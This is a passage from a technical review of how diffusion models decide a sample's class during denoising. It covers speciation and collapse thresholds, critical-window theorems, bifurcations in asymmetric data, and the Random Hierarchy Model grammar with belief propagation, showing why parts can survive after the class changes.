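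At a = 1 an original still returns to its group 77.5% of the time, so the second peak appears in the middle of the switch. Other definitions of the switch give other noise levels. Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, distinguish the splitting of the density from the point where the sampler's average pull starts to drive samples away from the midpoint. By their formulas, if two data points are each at distance 10 from the midpoint, the density splits when the noise variance is 100 times the signal fraction, but the random sampler's pull reverses at about 199 times, where the chance of return is 68%. The probability flow ODE pushes samples away from the midpoint at every noise level in this example. Anyone who says when the class is "decided" therefore needs to specify which event they mean.

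### Speciation

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) divides the reverse process into three stages. Samples first wander almost at random, then commit to a class, and may finally commit to one training example. The change from the first stage to the second is speciation. If Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, meaning the variance along the direction in which the data vary most, speciation occurs at

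t_S = ½ ln Λ

on the logarithmic clock, which is where ᾱ_tΛ = 1. For two groups, Λ = |μ|² + σ². With 1,000 coordinates and σ = 1, this puts speciation at a signal fraction of 1/1001, almost exactly where a = 1.

The formula needs no labels, so it is easy to apply to real data. Li and Chen report that it gave precise predictions for a simple model trained on two classes. The formula is also nearly the condition under which a Gaussian component of variance Λ loses half its correlation. The covariance can therefore predict when the switch happens, even though it can't explain why the outcome is one group or the other. The prediction depends on the classes differing along the direction of greatest variance. In a varied photograph collection, that direction may instead reflect overall brightness, and the formula would then give the time at which brightness is settled.

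### Collapse onto training examples

The change from the second stage to the third is collapse, the extreme form of memorisation. In collapse, a network that has learned only its training images turns a lightly noised training image back into the original, so we cannot learn how features are organised from which ones survive.

Collapse depends on how crowded the training images are. Noising turns each one into a cloud, and a noisy sample can be traced to a single image only while the clouds hardly overlap. For one kind of data with spread σ in every direction, the condition in *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* becomes

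(ln n)/d = ½ ln(1 + γσ²)

where n is the number of training images and γ = ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) is the signal-to-noise ratio. With a million images, 1,000 coordinates and σ = 1, the threshold is a signal fraction of 0.027, around step 596 of the linear schedule. At lower noise levels, a perfectly fitted network would reproduce training images exactly. The groups in the earlier example don't mix until about step 826, so there would be a long interval in which the group survives but the individual image doesn't.

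Adding training data does very little to prevent collapse. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* derives a similar condition for N binary variables that take the value favoured by their group with probability (1+m)/2. Avoiding collapse altogether requires more than e^(NH) training examples, where H is the entropy of one variable within a group. For 100 variables and m = 0.8, this is about 10¹⁴.

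Real networks don't fit their training sets perfectly, so whether collapse affects an experiment has to be tested. Li and Chen did this indirectly while trying to detect training images. They took 1,000 training and 1,000 held-out images from CIFAR-10, noised each for 50 of 100 steps, regenerated it ten times and measured the average distance from the original. A randomly chosen training image stayed closer to its original than a held-out one in 66% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. A distance cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out images correctly flagged only 2.3% of training images.

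This model evidently treated training images somewhat differently, but most of them still came back changed. The test covers one small model at one noise level, and collapse would be strongest at lower noise.

### Critical windows

Li and Chen replace the approximate calculations in the physics literature with proofs. They treat the data as a mixture of many components and ask what happens when the original samples come from a small set of them, such as brown cats. If the noise is strong enough to hide the differences between brown cats and other cats, but too weak to make cats overlap with anything else, the regenerated samples look like a random selection of cats. A critical window is a short range of noise levels over which the output changes from one such set to a larger one.

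The theorem requires each component to have a single, well-behaved peak. A whole class may not have one, because it can consist of many components, such as one around each picture. For Gaussian components of equal spread, the noise that hides the differences within a set depends mainly on the logarithm of the largest distance inside it. The noise at which outsiders start to mix in depends on the logarithm of the smallest distance to them. A feature therefore has its own window if samples that share it are much closer to each other than to everything else.

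One example in the paper has four groups on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with standard deviation 1. The two-group calculation, applied to neighbours, shows that the two groups on the left mix at a signal fraction of about 10⁻⁴, while the left and right pairs mix only at around 4 × 10⁻⁹. At signal fractions well between these levels, a sample that started at −14,900 ends in either of the left-hand groups and practically never on the right. The paper's simulation matched the predicted times.

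The Stable Diffusion experiment with cars is consistent with this explanation, since agreement on colour fell before agreement on size and background. Li and Chen interpret noising for 450 to 470 steps as sampling from cars that share the original's size and background but not its colour. The experiment shows that different features have different windows. It doesn't test whether distance determines where the windows are, because Li and Chen did not measure distances between these sets of cars in the model's latent space.

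The theory also has trouble with features that vary continuously. The theorem requires gaps between groups, and colour, height and orientation have none. Li and Chen point out that an orange car should turn red or yellow at a lower noise level than purple.

### A theorem without assumptions about the data

Li and colleagues later proved a more general result that makes no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap. Let A be the set the originals come from and B a larger set that contains it. Suppose that at some noise level

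- noised samples from A and from B are within distance ε of each other, and
- noised samples from B and from the rest of the data are at least 1 − ε² apart.

Then the regenerated samples are within distance ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2) of the distribution of B, where W is the share of the data outside B divided by the share inside it.

The first step of the proof is to compare runs that start from A with runs that start from B. The distributions of their noisy samples are within ε of each other, and putting both through the same reverse process can't increase the distance. The second step is to compare runs that start from B with fresh samples from B. These would have the same distribution if the reverse process were conditioned on the original coming from B. It isn't, but noisy samples from B hardly overlap with those from outside B, so the process rarely produces a sample outside B. Adding the two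 errors gives the bound.

If B contains half the data, W is 1 and ε = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.085. But if B is one of 1,000 equally common classes, W is 999 and the same ε gives a bound of about 35, which is useless because no distance exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 0.07 requires ε = 0.0001, which means the noised class can overlap with all the others by at most one part in a hundred million. For a dataset like ImageNet, the theorem is therefore useful only at noise levels where the class is almost certain to survive.

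The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a suitable noise level exists, because the noise needed to hide the differences within B may already mix B with the rest. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and show separately, for several kinds of data, that such noise levels exist and that the windows are narrow. For two Gaussian groups with σ = 1, they find a window around ln|μ| on the logarithmic clock whose width doesn't depend on dimension, in agreement with the direct calculation. Their guarantees are cautious, and with ε = 0.1 the window runs from about a = 3.9 to a = 0.05.

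The proof uses only the fact that noising has no memory, so it also covers masking and the deletion of a text's ending. One of their masking examples has just two possible texts, which are equally common and differ at k positions. If any of these positions remains visible, it identifies the text. If all k are hidden, the model has to guess. With a masking fraction t, the chance of getting the original back is therefore

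1 − t^k/2

For k = 10, this probability is 95% at t = 0.8 and 70% at t = 0.95. For k = 100, it is 99.7% at t = 0.95, and almost all of the drop occurs in the last few per cent of masking. Real topics leave weaker clues, since most words in a story about a cat could also appear in one about a dog.

For language models that write from left to right, solving a mathematics problem can be modeled as a random walk. A strong solver steps forward with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, about 495 visible steps are enough to tell which solver produced them. This number is the same whether the solution has 1,000 steps or 10,000, so deleting the end of a long solution makes little difference until only the first few hundred steps are left.

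### Branching measurements on binary data

*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* tests speciation with the branching variant of the experiment, in which two copies of a partly denoised sample are denoised independently from then on. The data are lists of N values, each +1 or −1, that tend to be positive in one group and negative in the other. Noise flips values at random. Speciation should occur when Θ_t²Λ = 1, where Θ_t is the fraction of the original signal left in each value.

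The test computes φ(t), the probability that both copies end in the same group, for several values of N. If the prediction is correct, the curves should cross at the predicted time and become steeper as N grows. For two equally common groups, they do, and they cross at φ = 0.770. The two-group Gaussian calculation gives 0.775 there, so replacing Gaussian noise with random flips makes almost no difference.

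When one group contains 90% of the data, the curves cross at 0.967, but two unrelated samples would already share a group 82% of the time. Comparisons of φ between datasets are misleading unless they account for each dataset's baseline.

The paper also uses black-and-white handwritten digits with 784 pixels. For ones and eights, Λ = 32.77, which predicts speciation at step 294 of 500. Samples from a trained network separate at about that time. However, the network received the digit's label while denoising, so the test shows when labelled runs diverge, not when the digit would be determined in a run without labels. The branching curves for three pairs of digits cross at the predicted time, which supports the theory for real data, but they were computed by applying a formula to the training images, so they don't test a trained network.

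A similar calculation for collapse, using films described by 1,128 yes-or-no tags, finds how often two copies would end at the same film. At the predicted collapse time, this frequency was nearly the same for three sets of 1,000 films from different genres.

### Two images generated together

*Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* extends the theory to models that produce two related outputs, such as video and sound. Its experiment pairs a handwritten digit with an altered copy, such as an inverted or blurred one. The sum of the two images contains their shared features, and the difference contains the features that differ between them. With coupling strength g, the noise variance is 1 − g for the sum and 1 + g for the difference.

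To measure branching, the researchers trained one classifier on the sums and another on the differences, then checked how often two copies received the same label from each. They corrected the result for chance:

(φ − φ_0)/(1 − φ_0)

where φ_0 is the agreement between unrelated samples. Their formula for the speciation time applies the threshold of 0.55 to this corrected value. With two equally common classes, that corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.775, which is again the value at a = 1.

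Without coupling, the sum and the difference reached the threshold at almost the same time. As g rose to 0.6, the sum settled earlier and earlier in denoising, meaning it could withstand more noise. This largely follows from the set-up, since at g = 0.5 the difference receives three times as much noise variance as the sum. The result confirms that the class can be settled in one part of a sample while still open in another, but it doesn't show that ordinary paired data behave this way.

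A separate test in the paper suggests that appearance can be a poor guide to when the class is settled. In deterministic runs of 200 steps without coupling, the model's estimate of the shared part came to resemble its final version about 64 steps before its estimate of the difference did. The branching test showed almost no such gap without coupling. The comparison is rough because the branching test used a random sampler and only two classes of digit.

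### When the groups are not mirror images

The two-group calculation relies on a symmetry that real classes lack. With it, the single peak at the midpoint splits into two equal peaks as noise decreases, which is called a pitchfork. Causin and Marta prove that without symmetry, a fold usually occurs instead. The original peak survives and drifts towards one group, while a second peak appears elsewhere, along with a saddle point between the two.

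Whether the new peak appears through a fold or a pitchfork depends on the skewness of the clean samples compatible with the noisy point where it appears. Symmetry makes their skewness zero along the line of the split, which gives a pitchfork, while any imbalance generally makes it non-zero, which gives a fold. Just below the threshold, the height of the barrier between the peaks grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from the threshold for a fold and as the square for a pitchfork.

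Causin and Marta tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They took 1,000 pictures from each of two classes, reduced them to their 30 main directions of variation, and used the exact score of the reduced data. For trousers and trainers, the barrier grew with an exponent of 1.501, as expected for a fold. When they added mirrored copies to make the data symmetrical, the exponent was 2.000.

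The first split separated trousers from trainers well. Its direction had a cosine of 0.996 with the line between the class averages, and a different class dominated each peak. Pullovers and coats overlap much more. For them, the cosine was only 0.23, and each peak contained a 60–40 mixture of the two classes, so the data had split along some other, unlabelled difference. A sudden change in a regenerated picture therefore isn't necessarily a change of class, and a picture may move from one overlapping class to the other without any sudden change.

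The analysis also explains how a network can be accurate on average and still lose the class at the wrong noise level. An error in the score shifts this threshold mainly through its component along the split between the classes. For trousers and trainers, an error of 0.01 in that direction would move the threshold by more than a tenth, while an equally large error at right angles had almost no effect. Two small trained networks, with overall errors of 4.4% and 5.0%, never developed separate peaks for the classes. Among larger networks, one with an error of 0.7% shifted the threshold four times as far as one with an error of 1.1%.

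### All layers fall together

Sclocchi and colleagues used two Gaussian groups as a control for their ImageNet measurements. The data, described in the supplement to their *PNAS* paper, had dimension d = 1024, and the classifier had six hidden layers of 64 units. They noised and denoised samples and compared the classifier's activations layer by layer, as they had for ImageNet. The similarity of the class output and that of the hidden layers dropped together near 0.6T. On ImageNet, the early layers became the most similar after the class had changed, but no such crossing appeared in the Gaussian data.

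The position of the drop has no special meaning, because it depends on how far apart the groups are. The missing crossing is more informative. In this kind of data the group is the last thing to disappear, so once it has changed, nothing else from the original is left for the early layers to detect. Separate groups can therefore explain why a class is lost abruptly, but not why an ear or a patch of colour outlasts it.

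The control doesn't prove that a hierarchy of parts explains why photographs behave differently. Its groups also differ from photographs in other ways. For example, they have the same variance in every direction, so broad patterns vary no more than fine ones. This matters because layers that combine components of very different variance can cross even in purely Gaussian data. Training a classifier on two simple groups also does little to make even its first layer represent anything except the group. The control would be a much stricter test if its groups had the frequency spectrum of photographs and its classifier were trained to report other properties as well as the group.

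## Why parts survive after the class has changed

In data made of two Gaussian groups, a sample that changes group keeps nothing from the original. Photographs seem to keep more, such as the paws and ears of a dog that has become a jaguar. To explain this, Sclocchi and colleagues used artificial data in which every sample is made of parts, which are made of smaller parts. Different classes can share the same parts, so a part may survive when the class changes.

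### A grammar that generates data

The data come from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of grammars with random rules. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to study how many examples a network needs to learn a hierarchical task. The grammar starts from a class label and runs for L rounds, each of which replaces every symbol with a group of s symbols from the level below. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely rules for replacing it. The last round produces s^L visible symbols, the leaves of the tree, and everything above them is hidden.

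The rules are chosen at random and then fixed. No two symbols may produce the same group, so a clean sample has exactly one possible tree and one class.

A grammar with v = 3, m = 2, s = 2 and L = 2 is small enough to write out by hand. Its classes are A, B and C, its hidden parts are K, M and N, and its leaves are 1, 2 and 3.

| Symbol | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | K M | N N |
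| B | M K | K N |
| C | N M | K K |
| K | 1 2 | 3 1 |
| M | 2 2 | 1 3 |
| N | 2 1 | 3 3 |

Class A might turn into K M, K into 1 2, and M into 1 3:

```
        A
      /   \
     K     M
    / \   / \
   1   2 1   3
```

The sample is then 1 2 1 3. Each class involves three choices between two rules, so it has eight samples. The whole grammar can produce 24 of the 81 strings of length four that three symbols can form.

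The rule density f is the fraction of possible groups that the rules use. Here it is 6/9, and in general it is

f = mv/v^s = m/v^(s−1)

If f = 1, every string is possible and the data have little structure. With a lower f, fewer combinations are valid, so a leaf is easier to predict from its neighbours.

### Working out the hidden symbols from noisy leaves

Suppose masking hides the first leaf of 1 2 1 3. The left pair could be 1 2, which comes from K, or 2 2, which comes from M. The right pair can only come from M. Since K M is a valid pair and M M is not, the rules imply that the left part is K, the missing leaf is 1 and the class is A.

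If masking hides the third leaf instead, the left part is certainly K, but the right part could be M or N. K M belongs to class A and K N to class B. All 24 samples are equally common, so an ideal model returns 1 2 1 3 half the time and 1 2 3 3 the other half. The second sample has changed class but still contains the part K and both its leaves, like an image of a leopard that has become a wolf but kept the leopard's ears.

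Larger grammars have too many samples to check one by one. Belief propagation gets the same probabilities by passing lists of numbers, called messages, along the branches of the tree. A symbol's upward message combines the evidence from the leaves below it:

up(y) ∝ Σ up(x_1) up(x_2) ⋯ up(x_s)

The sum is over the m rules that turn y into a group x_1, …, x_s. The downward message combines the evidence from the rest of the tree. For the first symbol in a group it is

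down(x_1) ∝ Σ down(y) up(x_2) ⋯ up(x_s)

where the sum is over all rules, from any parent y, that put x_1 in first place. The other positions work the same way. After each step, the numbers are rescaled to sum to 1. The probability of a symbol, given all the noisy leaves, is then proportional to up(x) · down(x).

In the example with the first leaf missing, the upward message for the left part gives K and M a probability of one half each. The downward message gives one half each to K and N, the two parts that can appear to the left of M. Only K has a non-zero value in both, so its probability is 1.

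The result is exact because the leaves below a symbol connect to the rest of the tree only through that symbol. One pass up the tree and one pass down are enough for every symbol.

The messages at the leaves depend on the type of noise. Under masking, a visible leaf has probability 1 for its own symbol, and a hidden leaf has probability 1/v for every symbol. For Gaussian noise, Sclocchi and colleagues represent a leaf as a list of v numbers, with a 1 at the position of its symbol and 0 elsewhere. After noising, symbol k has probability proportional to exp(√ᾱ_t x_k/(1−ᾱ_t)), where x_k is the noisy value at position k. At the top of the tree, the downward message is 1/v for every class because the model receives no label.

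To regenerate a sample, one draws a class according to its probability, then a rule for that class, and continues down to the leaves. The result is a draw from p(x_0 | x_t), the distribution that an ideal diffusion model samples from. In their follow-up paper, Sclocchi and colleagues compared this shortcut with running the reverse steps one at a time on masked samples of 256 leaves, and both methods gave the same statistics for how leaves change. Kang and colleagues also use belief propagation as the denoiser, so that their results on the grammar reflect the data and not a network's errors.

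### How belief changes from one level to the next

Belief propagation gives numbers for one grammar at a time. To find out when the class survives in general, Sclocchi and colleagues simplify the noise and average over all possible rules. The simplified noise has a level ε between 0 and 1. Every leaf has a belief of

p_0 = 1 − ε + ε/v

in its true symbol and ε/v in each of the others. "Belief" here means the probability in the upward message, so it leaves out evidence from elsewhere in the tree.

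Suppose each of a hidden symbol's s children has belief p in its true value. The belief that the whole group is right is then p^s. The remaining 1 − p^s is spread over the v^s − 1 wrong groups, but the grammar allows only mv − 1 of these. On average, a fraction (mv−1)/(v^s−1) of the wrong belief falls on valid groups, and the rest is discarded. This fraction is close to f, and the derivation uses it as the exact value of f.

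Some of the valid wrong groups still lead to the right parent, because a parent has m − 1 other rules. They make up (m−1)/(mv−1) of the valid wrong groups. The new belief in the true parent is the belief that leads to it, divided by all the belief that is left:

p' = [p^s + f·(m−1)/(mv−1)·(1 − p^s)] / [p^s + f·(1 − p^s)]

Applying the formula L times takes the belief from the leaves to the class. The formula is a mean-field approximation that replaces the messages, which vary from symbol to symbol, with their average, and averages the top and bottom of the fraction separately. Sclocchi and colleagues compared it with exact belief propagation on a tree of ten levels and found excellent agreement for the upward messages. The downward messages varied more around their predicted average, especially at low noise. Knowing a parent and all but one of its children doesn't always determine the missing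 child, since several of the parent's rules may fit.

### Why the class survives only if sf is below 1

In a very deep tree, the outcome depends on the formula's fixed points, the values at which p' = p. The formula always has one at p = 1, where there is no uncertainty at any level, and another at p = 1/v, where the belief is no better than a guess.

Suppose each child has a small error, so that p = 1 − δ. The chance that at least one of the s children is wrong is about sδ. Only a fraction f of the wrong groups are valid, so an error of about sfδ reaches the parent. If sf is below 1, errors shrink on the way up. If it is above 1, they grow, and in a deep enough tree even very light noise at the leaves eventually destroys all information about the class. The precise condition for errors to shrink is

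s·m(v−1)/(v^s−1) < 1

which is close to sf < 1 when v is large.

A low rule density f helps because most mistakes produce an invalid group, which can then be corrected using the neighbouring symbols. A larger group size s makes correction harder by adding more symbols that could be wrong, but with v and m fixed, it also makes f fall much faster than s rises.

When sf is below 1, a third fixed point p* appears between 1/v and 1. It is unstable. A belief that starts above p* climbs towards 1, and one that starts below it sinks towards 1/v. The class therefore changes suddenly in a deep tree, at the noise level where the leaves' belief equals p*:

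ε* = (1 − p*)/(1 − 1/v)

For groups of two, solving p' = p gives the simple result p* = (m−1)/(v−m).

### An example with 1,024 leaves

Sclocchi and colleagues' main example has v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 10. Its rule density f is about 8/32 = 0.25, so sf is about 0.5. Only one string in 4^1023 is valid. The unstable point p* is 7/24, or 0.292 (0.293 if f is rounded to 0.25), and the critical noise ε* is about 0.73.

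If the belief at the leaves starts at 0.4, it rises to 0.45, 0.52 and 0.60 over the first three levels and reaches 0.99 at the class. If it starts at 0.2, it falls to 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09, and by the tenth level it is 0.03, the value for a random guess. In simulations by Sclocchi and colleagues with the same rules but nine levels, the transition came at about 0.74.

To find out what a regenerated sample keeps, the downward messages have to be included as well. With q for the downward belief in a symbol's true value, the probability that the symbol keeps that value is

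pq / (pq + (1−p)(1−q)/(v−1))

The values in the table come from applying Sclocchi and colleagues' mean-field formulas for both directions to the ten-level example. Each third-level symbol is a hidden part that generates eight leaves.

| Noise ε | Belief from the leaf alone | Leaf survives | Part of eight leaves survives | Class survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.516 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
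| 0.70 | 0.322 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.273 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.225 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.128 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At ε = 0.5, the class is more likely to survive than any single leaf, because all 1,024 leaves provide evidence about it. At ε = 0.75, the class survives only slightly more often than chance (1/32), while two thirds of the leaves and half of the eight-leaf parts survive. This reversal is the layer crossing. Sclocchi and colleagues also found this reversal with exact belief propagation and in the activations of a network trained to classify the grammar's samples.

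At ε = 0.8, a leaf's own evidence gives its true symbol a belief of only 0.225, but evidence from its neighbours raises this to 0.44. The rules can still correct some errors locally, even though they no longer carry enough information up to the class. The probability that a part survives falls with its size, from 0.36 for two leaves to 0.27 for four and 0.18 for eight.

Parts can survive after the class has changed because each part can belong to more than one whole. The example has 256 rules at each level, so each of the 32 symbols is the left symbol in eight of them on average. Recovering that symbol perfectly still leaves about eight possible pairs, most of which have different parents. The class depends on how the parts combine, and heavy noise destroys that combination.

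Some features of a photograph, such as a leopard's spots, identify their class much more reliably than a symbol in the grammar identifies its parent. A feature that occurs in only one class can't survive intact in another. The grammar therefore explains the survival of features that several classes share, such as the ears of a dog and a jaguar. For the headlights that became armrests, this explanation works only if the shared part is a rounded shape rather than a headlight.

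### How different kinds of noise compare

Sclocchi and colleagues had to convert between the noise level ε and Gaussian diffusion, because ε is not a noise time or a signal fraction. They computed the average belief in the wrong symbols at each time and converted it into an effective ε. The survival curves for Gaussian diffusion then had much the same shapes as those for the simplified noise.

Masking is harder to convert to the simplified noise level ε. In the follow-up's simulations, the class changed when masking had hidden only about 30% of the leaves, although ε had to reach 0.74. The thresholds differ even though the average belief in a leaf's true symbol at a masking fraction t is 1 − t + t/v, which suggests that t should play the same role as ε.

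The two kinds of noise can give the same average belief at the leaves but different beliefs one level up. At t = 0.3 the average leaf belief is 0.71 for both. With the simplified noise, every leaf has a belief of 0.71, and one level up it rises to 0.81. With masking, each leaf is either known with certainty or completely hidden. In 49% of pairs both leaves are visible and identify their parent with certainty. Another 42% have one hidden leaf, so about nine pairs remain possible and the belief in the true parent is roughly 0.14. The remaining 9% have no visible leaf. The average belief one level up is therefore only about 0.55.

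### How much the result depends on the tree

In the doctoral thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) defends the grammar as a minimal model that is simple enough to solve but still predicts what happens in real data. Favero also lists ways it differs from language. Real sentences have irregular trees, the same words can have more than one valid structure, and some grammatical rules depend on context.

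Ambiguity would change the mathematics, because the fixed point at p = 1 depends on a clean group always determining its parent. If some groups had two possible parents, some symbols one level up would be uncertain even with perfect leaves, and resolving them would require evidence from elsewhere in the tree. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) studies a grammar of this kind. Its rules produce groups of two or three, so sentences vary in length from 2^L to 3^L, and a sentence can have several trees with different class labels. The paper examines how networks learn to parse such sentences, but it does not cover what survives noising and denoising.

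The number of levels also matters. With the same rules but only three levels, the mean-field formulas give the class a survival probability of 0.97 at ε = 0.2, 0.80 at 0.5, 0.38 at 0.7 and 0.13 at 0.8. The decline is gradual, and a leaf is more likely to survive than the class at all four noise levels. The class and leaf survival curves don't cross because three levels of error correction aren't enough to make the class more likely to survive than a leaf at low noise. By the same formulas, these rules need about seven levels for the curves to cross. Stricter rules need fewer, and four are enough when m = 2.

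The number of levels in a photograph is unclear. Sclocchi and colleagues break their snow leopard down into a head, then eyes, then edges, which is closer to three levels than to ten. Photographs could still have strict enough rules for a crossing, but nobody has measured their rule density, so the grammar can't predict where a real picture's class should change.

The theory uses an exact denoiser with access to all the grammar's rules, which Sclocchi and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption for a trained network. The rules are also equally likely, whereas some combinations of features in photographs are much more common than others. A model that defaults to the most common combinations would keep common features more often than rare ones, whatever their level.

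### Could a crossing occur without parts?

The argument that photographs have a hierarchical structure would be weaker if simpler data could produce the same crossing. Neither published control rules this out, because the two Gaussian groups lacked an image-like frequency spectrum and the Gaussian random field lacked classes. A natural third control would be data with both classes and an image-like spectrum.

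No published experiment appears to have tried this, and neither Sclocchi and colleagues nor Favero raises the question. Favero argues that Gaussian mixtures can't recombine surviving features into a new whole, and that Gaussian fields lack the complex dependencies of a grammar. He is right about each model, but he discusses them separately.

A calculation suggests that the combination could produce a crossing. Suppose pictures fall into two groups, and each picture has one broad component with variance 100, a hundred medium components with variance 1 within each group, and fine components with variance 0.01. The groups differ only in the medium components, which are centred at +0.3 in one group and −0.3 in the other. An early layer responds equally to the broad component and the fine ones, and its similarity is their average correlation. A deep layer responds only to the group.

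At a signal fraction of 0.9, the regenerated picture is in the same group as the original in more than 99% of runs, while the early layer's similarity is 0.54. At a signal fraction of 0.01, it is in the same group in 54% of runs, where chance is 50%, but the early layer's similarity is still 0.25. The class is therefore preserved better than the early layer's features at low noise but worse at high noise, although these pictures contain no parts.

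Under heavy noise, a broad component of variance λ loses half its correlation when ᾱ_tλ ≈ 1. The groups are in the middle of their switch when ᾱ_t|μ|² ≈ 1, where |μ| is the distance from the midpoint to each group's centre. The broad component therefore outlasts the group if λ is larger than |μ|². In the example, λ is 100 and |μ|² is 9. In the two-group control of Sclocchi and colleagues, |μ|² was 1,024 and the variance in every other direction was 1, so the group was bound to outlast everything else.

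Photographs may well meet the condition. Lighting and background vary greatly within a class, and class averages are so similar that the classifier in *Semantic Detour Flow* recognised very few of them. But since the averages are so similar, ImageNet's classes must differ mainly in other ways, and a mixture with different centres is a crude model of them. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a class can be decided at a definite noise level even if the classes have the same average.

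The nearest theoretical work is *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025), which analyses mixtures whose groups have arbitrary covariances. It finds that when the number of dimensions d is very large, the class is decided at the same time as it would be if each group were a single point, whatever the covariances. This result relies on the covariances becoming negligible after division by d, which doesn't happen for an image-like spectrum because the variance of a broad wave grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. The paper also doesn't compare when the class is decided with what survives in other features.

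The missing control would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could fit a Gaussian to the pictures of each ImageNet class, draw artificial pictures from the mixture, and noise and denoise them using the exact score. They could then train a classifier on the artificial pictures and compare its layers as before. If the layers crossed, the crossing in real photographs would no longer be evidence for parts, but if they didn't, the case for a hierarchy would be considerably stronger. The survey calls a sudden class change combined with smoothly varying low-level features "a signature of the hierarchical structure of the data", which is a stronger claim than the existing controls support.

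Another test could use real photographs and the method of Pan and colleagues, who measure how much an extra feature helps a denoiser. The denoiser would receive the coarse frequency bands first, then the outline of a part, such as an ear. If the outline still reduced the error at noise levels where the class had disappeared, the noisy picture would contain information about the ear that its broad colours don't supply. The grammar predicts this result, unlike the mixture in the example.

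### A hierarchy of samples is not enough

The word "hierarchy" can also refer to how samples relate to each other. Cats and dogs might form two clusters within a larger cluster of animals, even if none of the pictures are made of reusable parts. Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* and analyse data with clusters inside clusters at many scales. With an exact score, denoising first selects a broad branch of the tree of clusters, then successively finer branches until a single cluster remains.

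Noising and denoising such data should remove features in the opposite order, starting with the finest distinctions, as with Li and Chen's four groups on a line. If the class is the broad branch, it outlasts every finer distinction and no crossing occurs. The grammar behaves differently because its hierarchy lies inside each sample, where the same part can belong to many wholes.

Favero has a second argument for this kind of hierarchy besides the crossing. Under the grammar, changes are predicted to extend over the longest distances at the class transition, whereas in a Gaussian field the distance keeps growing until full noise. A mixture with many groups would be a useful control here too, because whether the class changes is most uncertain at the transition. Any features that depend on the class should therefore tend to change together there, even in data without parts.

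## Changes that come in blocks, in text and images

If a grammar generated the data, changing one hidden symbol should affect many visible tokens at once. In the small grammar of the previous section, replacing the hidden part M with N turns the leaves 1 3 into 2 1 or 3 3, so the first leaf always changes and the second changes half the time. A change further up the tree affects more leaves. Researchers can look for blocks of tokens that change together in real text and images without knowing the hidden symbols, because they only need to record which tokens change in each run.

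### Counting tokens that change together

Sclocchi and colleagues give each token i a variable σ_i, which is +1 if the regenerated token differs from the original and −1 if it is the same. They noise and denoise one original many times and compute, for each pair of positions,

C_ij = ⟨σ_i σ_j⟩ − ⟨σ_i⟩⟨σ_j⟩

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over runs. C_ij is positive if the two tokens tend to change in the same runs and zero if they change independently. The last step is to average C_ij over many originals.

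The correlations have to be computed separately for each original. If every token of one passage changes in every run and no token of another passage ever changes, then neither passage varies between runs, and every C_ij is zero. Pooling the runs would make all the tokens look perfectly linked, only because one passage is easier to change than the other.

The susceptibility, which physicists also use to study glasses, combines all the pairs into one number:

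χ = Σ_i Σ_j C_ij / Σ_i C_ii

Take four tokens that each change in half the runs. Tokens 1 and 2 always change together, as do tokens 3 and 4, but the two pairs are independent of each other. The values of C_ij are then

```
1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
```

The matrix entries add up to 8 and the diagonal adds up to 4, so χ = 2, the size of the blocks. χ would be 1 if all four tokens changed independently, because only the diagonal entries would be nonzero, and 4 if all four always changed together.

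When blocks differ in size, χ gives more weight to the larger ones. Three linked tokens and one independent token give χ = (9 + 1)/4 = 2.5, although the average block has two tokens. The numerator is also proportional to the variance of the number of changed tokens, so a large χ means that some runs change far more tokens than others.

### Why the blocks should be largest at the class transition

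At ICLR 2025, Sclocchi and colleagues presented their prediction that, in the Random Hierarchy Model, the distance over which changes are correlated becomes infinite at the class transition if the tree is infinitely deep.

A hidden symbol correlates changes in the leaves below it only if it changes in some runs and survives in others. At low noise, the symbols high in the tree always survive, so only small blocks change. At high noise, those symbols are lost in nearly every run, so again only small parts vary from run to run. Near the threshold, symbols at every level change in some runs and survive in others.

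The belief formula from the previous section shows how fast the blocks grow. Close to the threshold ε*, the belief at the leaves starts close to the unstable value p*. Each level multiplies its distance from p* by F′, the slope of the formula at that point, which is greater than 1. After ℓ levels the distance is roughly |ε − ε*| · F′^ℓ. Once it is no longer small, the symbols are either nearly certain or nearly pure guesses. This happens after about

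ℓ ≈ −ln|ε − ε*| / ln F′

levels. A symbol at that height has s^ℓ leaves below it, so the correlation length is

ξ ~ |ε − ε*|^(−ν), with ν = ln s / ln F′

For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, Sclocchi and colleagues report ν ≈ 1.78, although their formula gives about 1.89. With either value, halving the distance to the threshold multiplies the correlation length by between three and four.

They also calculate the correlation between any two leaves. They start from the lowest symbol that both leaves descend from and find how likely the two children leading to those leaves are to keep their values. They then work down each branch to find how likely each leaf is to keep its value, given what happened to the child above it.

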